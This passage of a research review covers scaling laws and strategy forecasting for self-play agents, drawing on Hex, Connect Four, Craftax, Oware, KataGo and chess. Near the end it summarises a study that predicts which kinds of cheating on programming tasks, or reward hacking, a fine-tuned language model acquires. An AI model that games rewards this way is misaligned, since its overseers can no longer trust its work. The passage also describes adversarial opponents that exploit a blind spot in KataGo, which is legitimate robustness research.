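The smooth frontier is good evidence against any single discovery that transforms an agent's results, but weaker evidence against smaller discoveries. The frontier combines the best agents from many runs, so it could look smooth even if each run had improved suddenly at a different point. The individual runs followed rough S-curves, which makes large hidden jumps unlikely, but an insight worth 50 points would be hard to spot on a graph that spans 2,000.

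Jones looked for insights only through their effect on ratings. He did not record which strategies the agents used at any stage, so his results could not be used to predict which ones they would use later. One basic pattern in Hex is the bridge, two stones of the same colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent plays in one of the cells, the owner can connect the stones by playing in the other. One could plot how often agents complete their bridges, or where they place their first stone, against compute.

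Without such counts, the Hex study leaves all four parts of a strategy forecast open. A developer could not use it to work out whether an agent defends its bridges, or whether the agent learned to do so before or after some other skill. Jones speculated that stronger agents may simply have more strategies to choose from, but did not examine what those strategies might be. Jones published the trained models, and other researchers later tested whether the models had learned particular patterns.

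Jones writes that the smooth scaling could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. If it is general, researchers with small budgets could learn about problems far too large for them to study directly. The largest Hex runs used about 10^17 FLOPs, several hundred thousand times less than OpenAI Five.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros provide evidence from two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Connect Four players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. Pentago players try to line up five on a flat board, and they end each turn by rotating one quarter of it. A player has at most seven possible moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago.

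Neumann and Gros trained networks of different sizes for 10,000 updates and repeated each training run six times with different random seeds. They rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. They searched up to 300 positions per move and kept the batch size fixed at 1,024 positions, so their results for these games don't show the effect of batch size either.

Elo again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute until the agents approached perfect play. Neumann and Gros express the slope as an exponent. Since a rating is 400 × log10 of an agent's strength g, a gain of c points for each tenfold increase in compute means that

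g ∝ C^(c/400)

and two agents with compute CA and CB should score according to

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + (CB/CA)^α), where α = c/400

They found α = 0.55 in both games. They estimate that Jones's results imply an exponent of about 1.3 for Hex, which agrees with 510/400 ≈ 1.28.

| | Hex | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute exponent | about 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Elo points for 10 times the compute | 510 | 220 | 220 |
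| Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | 71% | 59% | 59% |
| Network size exponent | not reported | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Strength rises predictably in all three games, but at very different rates. A developer who used the Hex slope to plan a Connect Four run would overestimate the gain from ten times the compute by 290 points. Neumann and Gros do not know why the exponents differ. They suggest that the cause may be the games or the networks, since Jones increased depth and width together while they increased only width. They also did not tune most of their settings, and they warn that tuning could change the exponents. The evidence so far supports measuring the slope separately for each game and training setup.

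The size exponents of 0.88 and 0.87 describe how strength grows with the number of parameters when training is long enough not to limit it. In that case, ten times the parameters adds about 350 points. Larger networks had a smaller advantage early in training, and the exponent rose towards its final value as training went on. Comparing network sizes in short pilot runs would therefore underestimate how much a larger network would help in the full run.

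The two exponents determine how the best network size grows with compute. If strength grows as N^0.88 with the number of parameters N, and as C^0.55 with compute C at the best network size, then the best N must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the network should have about four times as many parameters. Neumann and Gros found that the sizes of their best agents fitted this prediction closely in both games. At the best size, training stopped well before the agents had finished improving, because using the same compute to train a larger network produced a stronger agent.

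All the ratings come from games among similar agents, and if those agents shared a narrow set of strategies, the trend might disappear against other opponents. To test this, Neumann and Gros built a second set of Connect Four players from a program that solves the game perfectly, and weakened them to varying degrees by adding randomness to their choice of moves. When they recalculated the ratings without any games between two AlphaZero agents, the size exponent was almost identical. The trend is evidently not an artefact of the agents' shared habits, although the new opponents all based their moves on the same solver.

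Other measurements of the same agents were much less regular. Neumann and Gros used the solver to label Connect Four positions with the correct result and the best moves, then compared the networks' outputs with these labels. The positions came from random play, so many were unlike those in a normal game. As the networks grew, their errors in predicting the result first fell and then rose. Their move probabilities improved with size but remained far from the solver's, and the smallest networks did worse than a uniform guess over the legal moves. A developer tracking these errors instead of Elo would have had no reliable trend to extrapolate, even though the agents' strength was rising predictably.

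## How strength forecasts fare on larger runs, and where they break

A curve that fits past results may still fail on the next run, so a forecast needs testing on runs that weren't used to fit it. Jones did this by predicting results on larger Hex boards from smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues tested a situation developers face more often, where the game stays the same and only the compute grows. Their forecasts held up fairly well over a hundredfold increase in compute. But in some other games, strength stopped following the curve, and in Go, a program with a very high rating had a serious weakness that the rating didn't reveal.

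### An Elo rating for games without opponents

Trained agents cannot play each other in single-player games such as Starpilot and Craftax, so Zheng and colleagues reserved 1,024 fixed instances of each game for testing and had every agent play all of them. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher total reward on an instance won that contest, and a tie counted as half a win for each. Zheng and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from these results and set the rating of random play to zero.

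For each compute budget, they trained networks of several sizes, ten times each with different random seeds. They then fitted a parabola to the ratings as a function of the logarithm of network size, and took its peak as the best rating for that budget. A straight line through the peaks for budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs gave the two forecasts:

Starpilot rating = 241 × log10(C) − 3,186

Craftax rating = 224 × log10(C) − 1,987

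At 10^18 FLOPs, they again trained networks of several sizes and compared the best rating with the forecast. At 10^19 FLOPs, they trained only the size that was optimal under their fitted law.

| Game | Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Win-rate error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | +5.8 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6.4 |
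| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11.3 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11.4 |

The last column gives the error as a win rate. An agent with the rating predicted for Starpilot at 10^18 FLOPs would win 55.8% of contests against an agent with the actual rating, whereas an exact prediction would give 50%.

The forecasts for 10^19 FLOPs were too high by about 80 Elo points. The finished agents were as strong as the fitted formulas predict for a little less than half that compute. This is a good result for a forecast at a hundred times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The Craftax agent also scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published agent, although it trained on 135 billion frames and the earlier agent on 4 billion.

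The Craftax results give some reason for caution about a further tenfold increase. The forecast was too low at 10^18 FLOPs and too high at 10^19. For agents with the recommended network size, the rating rose by 123 points between the two budgets, just over half the 224 the formula predicts. The Starpilot rating rose by 210 points, much closer to the predicted 241. Two budgets are too few to show whether the Craftax curve is bending, but the error may not stay at 80 points on larger runs.

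### Why the average score was harder to predict

Zheng and colleagues made the same kind of forecast for the mean episode return, the average total reward per game. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the smaller runs well but gave a much worse prediction for 10^18 FLOPs than the Elo line did. In Craftax, a straight line did not fit the smaller runs, and its error at 10^18 FLOPs was very large.

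Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, had already used Starpilot to explain the difficulty. An agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Its average score can therefore rise slowly while it is learning a lot, then quickly with little further learning.

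The Elo method avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. If the designers doubled every total above 10 points, the mean return would change, but the winner of each contest and the ratings would not. This removes one source of irregularity, the designers' choice of how many points to award for each achievement. It doesn't guarantee that the ratings will follow a straight line, which Zheng and colleagues had to establish by experiment.

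But a rating is harder to interpret. A developer cannot tell from a Craftax rating of 2,186 how deep the agent gets into the dungeons or whether it fights on the way. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo compares agents only within a closed group and has no direct connection to the task. A developer who cares about a particular achievement would still have to forecast it separately.

Hilton and colleagues dealt with irregular scores in another way. They defined an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute that any network in the same family needs to reach the same mean return. They found that it follows the formula

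(intrinsic performance)^(−β) = (Nc/N)^αN + (Ec/E)^αE

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of time steps of experience, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The formula helps a developer decide how to divide compute between a larger network and longer training. It cannot predict a score that no agent has reached yet. By definition, the best agent trained with 10^18 FLOPs has an intrinsic performance of 10^18, and converting that number into a score requires runs that have already achieved the score.

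In some games, Hilton and colleagues found an ordinary measure that did scale smoothly. In CoinRun, where an agent either collects a coin or fails, a tenfold increase in compute reduced the ratio of failures to successes by a factor of about 2.5 on the easy setting and 3 on the hard one. In a one-against-one version of Dota 2, the TrueSkill rating also scaled smoothly, except among the strongest agents. Hilton and colleagues suspect that their type of network had a maximum attainable rating, which a straight line fitted to the weaker agents would miss.

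They also found that their formula fitted well only when they left out the start of training. In most of their games, excluding the first 1/64 of the run was enough, but in a simple digit-recognition task the fitted constants kept changing well past that point. A pilot run that ends during this early period could give the wrong slope even if later results follow a regular law.

### How a change of strategy reversed the order of two networks

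Zheng and colleagues compared two network sizes in Craftax and found an exception to developers' usual expectation that the best network size grows with the compute budget.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Stronger network | What the agents had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | larger | to fight, with little success at entering the dungeon |
| 3 × 10^14 | smaller | to enter the dungeon while avoiding fights |
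| 10^15 | larger | not described in detail |

The likely cause is the rule for leaving a level in Craftax. On most levels, an agent must first defeat at least eight enemies, but on the first level the door to the dungeon below is open from the start. This door is surrounded by stone in the middle of a mountain, so reaching it is harder than defeating enemies. Agents therefore learn to fight first, and the larger network is better at fighting.

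With more training, the agents learn to reach the door, which earns a larger reward. Fighting would still earn points on the first level, but the agents no longer need it and largely stop. They replace one skill with another instead of accumulating skills, so the larger network's extra capacity is of little use. The smaller network has an advantage at this stage because it needs fewer operations per frame and can therefore train on more frames with the same compute.

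By 10^15 FLOPs, the larger network was ahead again. Zheng and colleagues do not explain in detail how it regained the lead. One possible reason is that agents have to defeat eight enemies on the dungeon's first floor before they can go deeper, so they need to fight again and now combine both skills.

The explanation for the reversal is a conjecture, but records of what the agents achieved support it. At the budget where the smaller network took the lead, agents succeeded more often at entering the dungeon but less often at defeating enemies. Zheng and colleagues compare this to ray interference, a known reinforcement learning problem in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

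In this case, a change of strategy altered the relationship between compute and strength. A developer who compared the two networks at 3 × 10^14 FLOPs would have wrongly chosen the smaller one for the full run. A strategy forecast from the same runs would also have wrongly predicted agents that avoid fights, although the rules require fighting on the later levels.

The reversal did not affect the Elo forecast, because Zheng and colleagues fitted it to budgets of 10^15 FLOPs and above. But a developer could not tell from the fitted line whether another reversal would occur at a larger budget. Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling depends on how a game's rewards and rules interact, and that a single law may not hold for all environments. They also tested only one learning algorithm, and another might not produce the same reversal.

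### Larger networks that play worse

The larger Craftax network fell behind only briefly. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros describe a more serious failure in AlphaZero agents trained on Checkers and on Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds. Elo at first rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, as it had in Connect Four and Pentago, but beyond a certain network size it abruptly started to fall. A drop in performance as the network or the compute grows is called inverse scaling.

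If a developer had done pilot runs only with networks below the turning size, the results would have fitted a straight line. The developer would have predicted that the next larger network would be stronger, but it would have been weaker. More pilot runs at small sizes would have made the line more precise and the developer more confident, but would not have improved the prediction.

Neumann and Gros trace the problem to which positions the agents see most often. When they trained another set of Oware agents with different settings, the ratings went higher, so the first set had not reached perfect play.

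In Connect Four and Pentago, the number of times a position occurs follows Zipf's law. If one ranks the positions from the most to the least common, then

frequency of the position with rank n ∝ 1 / n^α

with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. With α = 1, the hundredth most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one. The most common positions are openings, because every game begins from the same board and the possibilities multiply with each move.

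Oware and Checkers also begin this way, but captures remove pieces until one player has none left. With few pieces left, the number of possible positions shrinks again and different games often end in the same positions, so many of the most common positions are endings. In Oware, the share of late positions jumps from zero to more than 80% at one point in the ranking.

Small Oware networks predicted the result well from the common opening positions, but their error was up to ten times as large where most positions were from late in the game. Larger networks were better at the late positions and worse at the openings. This is a poor trade-off because an agent can search through the few remaining moves in most endings, but the openings are too complex for that.

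The largest network's error on openings fell early in training, levelled off and then rose again, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that late positions give the network a stable training target because their results are nearly settled, while the value of an opening changes as the agents' play changes, which makes it easier to forget. On this account, small networks avoid this problem because they lack the capacity to learn many late positions.

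This explanation has gaps. When the researchers removed all the late positions from the Oware training data, the inverse scaling remained. In Checkers, late positions take over more gradually, which makes their influence harder to show. The evidence comes from only four games, two with inverse scaling and two without.

If the explanation is broadly right, a pilot run could give a warning that the Elo curve does not. The unusual mix of positions comes from the rules, so it should also appear in games played by small networks. Before relying on a forecast for a larger network, a developer could count how many of the most common positions occur late in the game. This would show whether the game shares a feature with the two where the forecast failed, though it would not give the turning size. Neumann and Gros do not expect the same pattern in chess or Go, where games usually end with many pieces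 or stones still on the board.

### Language models that set their own problems

Language-model developers also use a looser kind of self-play, in which one model creates tasks and another learns from them. Two studies from 2026 fitted scaling laws to such training, but neither tested its scaling laws on a substantially larger run.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They started with 3,323 problems and three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. The Solver tries to solve the problems. For each unsolved problem, the Conjecturer writes a related one that should be easier, and the Guide scores it for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer gets the highest reward for problems that the Solver can solve only occasionally and that the Guide rates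 highly.

The researchers kept the model size fixed and scaled the length of the run. They measured compute by C, the number of outputs the models had generated, and fitted an S-curve to the share of the original problems solved so far:

share solved = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the initial share, A is the share the curve approaches in a very long run, Cmid is the midpoint, and B controls the steepness. With the Guide, the fitted A was 67.1%.

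To check the fit, Bailey and colleagues removed up to the last 30% of the data from the same run and fitted the curve again. The predicted limit fell by only 1.6%. This is encouraging, but it only tests a forecast for a run about 1.4 times as long as the shortened one, while Zheng and colleagues forecast results for 100 times the compute. Bailey and colleagues treat the fitted limits as a supplement to long runs rather than a replacement.

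The Conjecturer's problems were much less stable than the curve. In a run without the Guide's scores, it began to produce strange problems after about 4 million generations. More than 80% of them eventually required a proof that at least one of several claims was true, compared with less than 10% of the original problems. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the original length. These problems were hard enough to earn a reward, but they did little to help the Solver with the original problems.

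A pilot run of 2 million generations would probably have ended before this change. The fitted solve rate wouldn't have revealed it either, because the predicted limit without the Guide was 65.5%, only 1.6 percentage points lower than with it, and the fitted limit varied by about 1.1% when the researchers randomly left out half of the data. The Conjecturer's behaviour had changed completely, but someone looking only at the solve rate would have seen a slightly less effective training method. Bailey and colleagues designed the Guide's scoring rules by doing a long test run, reading the problems it produced and noting their flaws.

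*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, a generator and a learner, from random parameters. The generator wrote short programs in a very simple programming language, and the learner tried to predict the numbers they printed. The generator earned a reward for programs that extended what the learner had recently been learning. The researchers tested the learner on text, images, music and other natural data that it had never trained on.

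They scaled the size of the models, the number of training rounds and the number of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged. For each type of data, they fitted the law

error = E + A × C^(−α)

in which E is an error that more compute cannot remove. For text, the exponent was 0.123, so ten times the compute removed about a quarter of the error above this floor. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and Cowsik and colleagues do not report a larger run held back to test the curves. They describe whether the results persist in larger models as the most immediate question.

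The generator's programs printed arithmetic sequences at the start of training, geometric sequences by round 256, and Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic sequences by round 512. In a sample of 164 million random programs, the researchers found arithmetic sequences but none of the others, so training strongly affected which tasks the generator produced. The scaling law relates only prediction error to compute, so nobody could have used it to predict whether or when Fibonacci sequences would appear.

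### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

An accurate forecast of an agent's rating can still miss important weaknesses in how it plays. KataGo, a freely available Go program trained by self-play, is far stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to human amateurs.

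The opponent exploits an error in how KataGo judges large groups of stones that form a ring, but doesn't play Go well in general. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the opponent captures the group. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games.

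Elo cannot represent these results because they form a cycle: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the specialised opponent, and the specialised opponent beats KataGo. By the Elo formula, the specialised opponent's 97.3% score against KataGo implies a lead of more than 600 points, so it should easily beat any amateur. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger, so one might have expected a program at KataGo's level to be safe from them.

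Extra search did not solve the problem either. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Search makes KataGo harder to beat, but Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex using ratings, and a higher rating did not remove this weakness.

Testing an early version of KataGo would not have reliably revealed the problem. Wang and colleagues also trained opponents against earlier snapshots from KataGo's training. The method that beat the final network also worked against a snapshot from about a quarter of the way through training, but it did not work well against a very early one. A method that beat the very early snapshot did not work well against later ones. A sufficiently advanced pilot run can therefore share a weakness with the full run, but a less advanced one may have different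 weaknesses.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the blind spot by starting a small share of its self-play games from the kind of position that exposed it. This stopped the original opponent, but after more training, a new version of that opponent won 47% of its games against an updated network.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly.

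| Defence | Result against known attacks | Result against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from troublesome positions | stopped the original opponent | a new opponent won 65% of games against the December 2023 network |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | usually beat the opponents from earlier rounds | a separately trained opponent won 81% of games |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | still lost to the original opponent when using little search | a retrained opponent won even when the program used much more search |

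The second defence resembles an autocurriculum. All the opponents from the nine rounds exploited ring-shaped groups, but they varied the size and position of the groups and the stones inside them. A human player would see these as minor variations that call for much the same defence, but learning to handle one gave the program little protection against the next. Someone who had watched the first few rounds could have predicted the general type of attack in later ones, but not which version would succeed. Even the general type was not certain, since another opponent beat the December 2023 network with an unrelated trick.

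The third defence tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, the type of network that KataGo and several other affected Go programs use, and found that they are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that only meets opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may never explore the positions that would expose its errors. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, also mentions the nature of Go as a possible cause. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet.

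The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known flaws of such programs. KataGo's training site announced new, very strong networks in March and April 2026, but their strength in ordinary games does not show whether they have the same weakness. Someone would have to train a new opponent against them to find out.

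## What board-game agents learn while their strength rises

Researchers can learn what a rating doesn't measure by training a new opponent, as they did with KataGo, or by testing an agent for particular pieces of knowledge at successive points in its training. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examines when some of Jones's Hex agents learned patterns that human players teach to beginners. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) addresses similar questions about chess. Most of this evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during a run. Comparing the checkpoints of one run can show what a shorter run would have missed, but not what a run with a smaller network or batch would have.

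### Two tests for a bridge

Lovering and colleagues took nine concepts from strategy guides for Hex. Seven are useful patterns, mostly ways of linking stones to each other or to an edge. The other two are kinds of empty cell that neither player should bother to fill. The simplest of the nine is the bridge, two stones that their owner can always connect through one of two empty cells.

A network might contain information about bridges that the agent never uses. An agent might complete bridges by searching ahead, even if its network doesn't represent them. The researchers therefore used one test for what the network represents and another for what the agent does.

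The first test uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations. The researchers generated about 2,500 boards for each concept. For the bridge, for example, some boards contained a bridge among random enemy stones, and in others the researchers scattered the bridge's stones. They fed the boards to the network, recorded one layer's activations, and trained the probe to tell the two kinds of board apart.

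A probe can learn to separate many arrangements of stones from activations that have nothing to do with Hex, so high accuracy alone would prove little. As a control, the researchers shuffled the cells of every board in the same random way. The shuffled boards hold the same information, but the stones of a bridge are no longer placed where they can connect. The researchers then trained a second probe to detect the concept from the network's activations on these boards. If the probes scored, say, 90% on real boards and 65% on shuffled ones, the researchers would credit the network with only the 25-point difference.

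The second test puts the agent in a position it can win only by using the concept. For the bridge, the researchers joined each stone to one of the agent's edges, so that completing the bridge would win the game. They also gave the opponent a nearly finished chain through the same spot. The opponent plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the agent must play in the other or lose. The researchers used 100 such positions for each concept.

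The threat of losing matters because AlphaZero gets the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one. In one position where the agent was certain to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games. Such an agent might have learned how a bridge works and still play elsewhere, then win later.

### When one Hex agent learned its patterns

Lovering and colleagues mainly studied one of Jones's best 9 × 9 agents, whose network has eight layers of 512 neurons each. They compared its 21 checkpoints and found that its use of the concepts began to improve about halfway through training. It could use the bridge reliably from about 60% of the way through, and by the end it could use all seven useful patterns.

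"Halfway" probably refers to the sequence of checkpoints. Jones spaced them exponentially, so the middle checkpoint may come well before half the compute has been used. If compute grew 10,000-fold between the first checkpoint and the last, the middle one would come at 1% of the total. A pilot run with a tenth of the compute might then show most of these patterns, whereas one that stopped a tenth of the way through the checkpoints would show none.

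In this run, the agent's rating rose as it began to use the concepts. The concepts developed in parallel, in no obvious order from simple to complex. This differs from hide-and-seek, where agents developed each strategy in response to the previous one.

The search passed the forced tests before the network could pass them alone, and the agent's play also improved before the probe results did. This is likely because the search looks a few moves ahead, so it can detect that the opponent is about to win and override the network's preferred move. The network then gradually learns the concept by imitating the search.

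At a given checkpoint, the agent with search already made moves that its network would make unaided only later. This gives some support to using extra search to preview later play. However, the forced positions are very close to the end of the game, where a short search is enough, so they don't show whether a larger search would also preview a plan that takes 20 moves to work.

In about 25% of the relevant tests, even the finished agent played in cells that could not affect the result. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid such moves once it is winning. If so, longer training with the same reward might never remove the habit. Someone could have predicted it from the reward without a pilot run, but not from the agent's rating, because a wasted move in a won game does not change the result.

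### Comparing Hex networks of different sizes

Lovering and colleagues also tested three other agents of Jones's, with networks of 8 × 256, 4 × 512 and 2 × 1,024 (layers × neurons). This is the closest available test of whether a small Hex run reveals the strategies of a large one. The 8 × 256 network has roughly a quarter as many connections between its layers as the main network, while the 2 × 1,024 network has about the same number but is much shallower.

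The four-layer and two-layer agents also learned to use the seven patterns, and both their searches and their networks passed more of the tests during training. The networks stored the patterns in a similar way, too. In the main network, the probes worked best on the final layers when a pattern would win the game at once and on the middle layers when it would only help later, and the shallower networks showed the same tendency.

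All four agents were strong. Playing first against MoHex, the perfect player, three of them won 92% of their games and the 8 × 256 agent won 77%. The comparison therefore suggests that strong agents of different shapes learn the same basic patterns, but it provides no evidence about the small networks in Jones's study that levelled off well below perfect play. Those networks may complete bridges and lose for other reasons, or they may never have learned the bridge pattern.

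Anyone could test this with fairly little compute. All the experiments on the four agents took about 24 GPU-hours, and Jones's weaker networks are also public. But each of the four agents comes from a single training run, so a proper comparison would also need repeated runs to separate the effect of size from chance.

### The first tenth of a chess run

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess for a million updates and probed its network for about 200 concepts. They took 93 of these from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They probed every checkpoint on the same positions from human games, so any change in a probe's accuracy had to come from the network.

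| Updates | Share of the run | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1.6% | the network's estimate of the result began to reflect material, the total value of each side's pieces |
| 25,000–60,000 | 2.5–6% | the network went from nearly random opening moves to standard ones |
| about 32,000 | 3.2% | probes for many concepts began to improve, and king safety, threats and mobility began to affect the estimate |
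| 128,000 | 12.8% | the values the network placed on individual pieces settled near the conventional ones |

A pilot run of 20,000 updates would have revealed almost nothing about openings, but 60,000 updates would have been enough to find the main ones. At the start of training, the four most common human replies to a king's-pawn opening together had 20% of the network's probability, as expected if all 20 possible moves were equally likely. By 60,000 updates, their share had risen to 80%.

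Some moves that appear early don't last. After both sides had advanced their king's pawns, the network briefly favoured advancing the queen's pawn as well, then switched to a knight move. Lovering and colleagues mention a similar case in Go, where AlphaZero adopted common human corner sequences during training and later abandoned them. A pilot that ended during one of these phases would have predicted a strategy that the full run gave up.

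These checkpoints are a fair substitute for shorter runs because the learning rate stayed constant for the first 100,000 updates. A separate run of 60,000 updates with the same settings would, apart from chance, match the beginning of the long one. It would not match if the developer fit the whole schedule of learning-rate cuts into the shorter run. McGrath and colleagues also expect the timing of the openings to depend on how often the program updates the network that generates the games. They studied only the settings that produced the strongest agent, so their timings may not hold for a setup that uses less computation.

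The probes can detect only concepts that someone has defined. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, used a more open-ended method. Before seeing the other results, he looked at samples of 100 games between successive checkpoints and described how the play differed. The agent at 16,000 updates lost to the one at 32,000 because it misjudged material in complicated exchanges. Between 32,000 and 64,000, the main improvement was in king safety, and by 128,000 the agent was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. An expert could compare two pilot runs in the same way and might notice a strategy that nobody had thought to count.

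### What changes when the run is repeated

McGrath and colleagues repeated the concept probes on a second training run with a different random seed. The plots matched closely, so the timing of basic chess knowledge does not seem to be specific to one run. The network's choice of first move also narrowed to a similar degree in three runs, each ending with a spread equivalent to an even choice among seven or eight of the 20 possible moves.

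The runs did not always settle on the same moves. The clearest example is the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's third move attacks a black knight with a bishop. Black can reply with a knight move, the Berlin defence, or attack the bishop by advancing a pawn to a6. The table gives the probability that the network assigned to each reply after a million updates.

| Run | Berlin defence | Pawn to a6 |
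|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each of the four networks strongly preferred one reply, but only one of the other three shared its preference. A forecast from any one run would therefore have been wrong about two of the others. A pilot run here would already have had the full batch size, network and training length, so making it larger would not have helped.

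Repeating the pilot helps, but the runs can agree by chance. If the two replies are equally likely to become the preferred one, three pilots will all agree a quarter of the time. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the replies, which would explain why the networks could settle on either. A single pilot probably predicts knowledge that every strong player needs, such as the value of a queen, better than it predicts a choice between equally good moves.

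Chance can also decide whether a phase occurs at all. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid, with no opponent to create new problems. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some games and in a random place in the rest. The mouse usually began by moving up and left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. With one combination of settings, some runs went through the middle phase and others skipped it, although only the random seed differed.

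The researchers fitted a formula for when the middle phase begins:

updates = −180 + 688 × α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

Here α is the share of games with randomly placed cheese, and γ controls how much the mouse values later rewards. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula predicts that the phase begins after about 990 updates. Its error was at most about 9%, but Elliott and colleagues don't report a test on settings left out of the fit. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, it predicts a start after about 1,740 updates, but every run with those settings skipped the phase, so the formula can't be used to predict whether the phase will occur.

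### A signal before the first correct move

In Hex, the agent's move scores improved before its play did. For each forced position, Lovering and colleagues checked whether the correct move scored more than one standard deviation above the average of all moves. Several moves can exceed this threshold at once, so the correct move can exceed it without being the agent's first choice. The share of positions in which the correct move exceeded the threshold rose earlier than the share in which the agent played it.

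The researchers could read the board's layout (which cells are neighbours) from the network only after the agent's play had started to improve, so the network was not learning the layout first. They call the information it learned earlier "pre-conceptual" and leave open what it consists of.

Nobody appears to have used such a signal to predict a later strategy in self-play. Researchers found the Hex result in hindsight, when they already knew the correct moves and that the agent would learn them. To forecast a strategy, they would need to fix a threshold in advance and test it on new runs, including some in which the strategy never appears, so that they could count false alarms.

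*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) ran such a test, but on small language models. The test was whether an early signal could forecast induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it the first time. The signal was the formation of a component that attends to the previous token (a word or piece of a word), a known step towards induction. In 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training updates, and the signal typically appeared 975 updates earlier. The order in which the runs showed the signal almost perfectly matched the order in which they developed induction. A rule based on the training loss predicted that order equally well, but only 50 updates in advance.

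Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. In a third language, where attending to the previous token is useful in itself, the signal appeared in all 10 runs that Howe had made incapable of learning induction. Requiring an early change in the model's behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms.

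The warning time also depended on the training settings. Halving the batch size made the gap between the signal and the ability 2.35 times as long. The signal's relative timing stayed roughly constant, at about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance. Howe based a new rule on this ratio, and it held in all five runs of a further test.

At that ratio, a pilot run must cover five-sixths of the distance to the new strategy before the signal appears, which limits how much training it could save. A run a tenth as long would give no warning. If the same ratio applied to hide-and-seek, which nobody has tested, the first sign of box surfing would have appeared at around 320 million episodes. The researchers would also have needed to know what to look for, because Howe's method relies on a precursor that earlier work had already identified.

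EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* is closer to the Hex signal, because it tracks the probability of a behaviour while the behaviour is still rare. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on examples of cheating in programming tasks and tried to predict which other kinds of cheating it would pick up. They started the model's reasoning with a few words written by a copy trained to cheat. They then estimated how often the model would cheat without this opening, based on how likely it was to write those words itself and how often cheating followed them.

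Early in training, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. But when the researchers used only the first few checkpoints to rank 16 cases by how steeply the estimate was rising, the six in which cheating later exceeded 10% all ranked above the other ten. A simpler measure, the probability of an example of cheating without any reasoning, did no better than guessing. That is discouraging for the Hex signal, since the score of the correct move is a similarly simple measure.

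EleutherAI acknowledges that the test was easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not been trained to cheat, so the method mostly had to distinguish those models from the one that had. The training was also supervised, with examples to imitate, whereas a self-play agent has to discover a strategy before it can learn from it.

*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a summary measure of an agent's internal representations gives an early indication of its final reward. This measure could improve forecasts of how strong an agent will become, but not of which strategies it will use.

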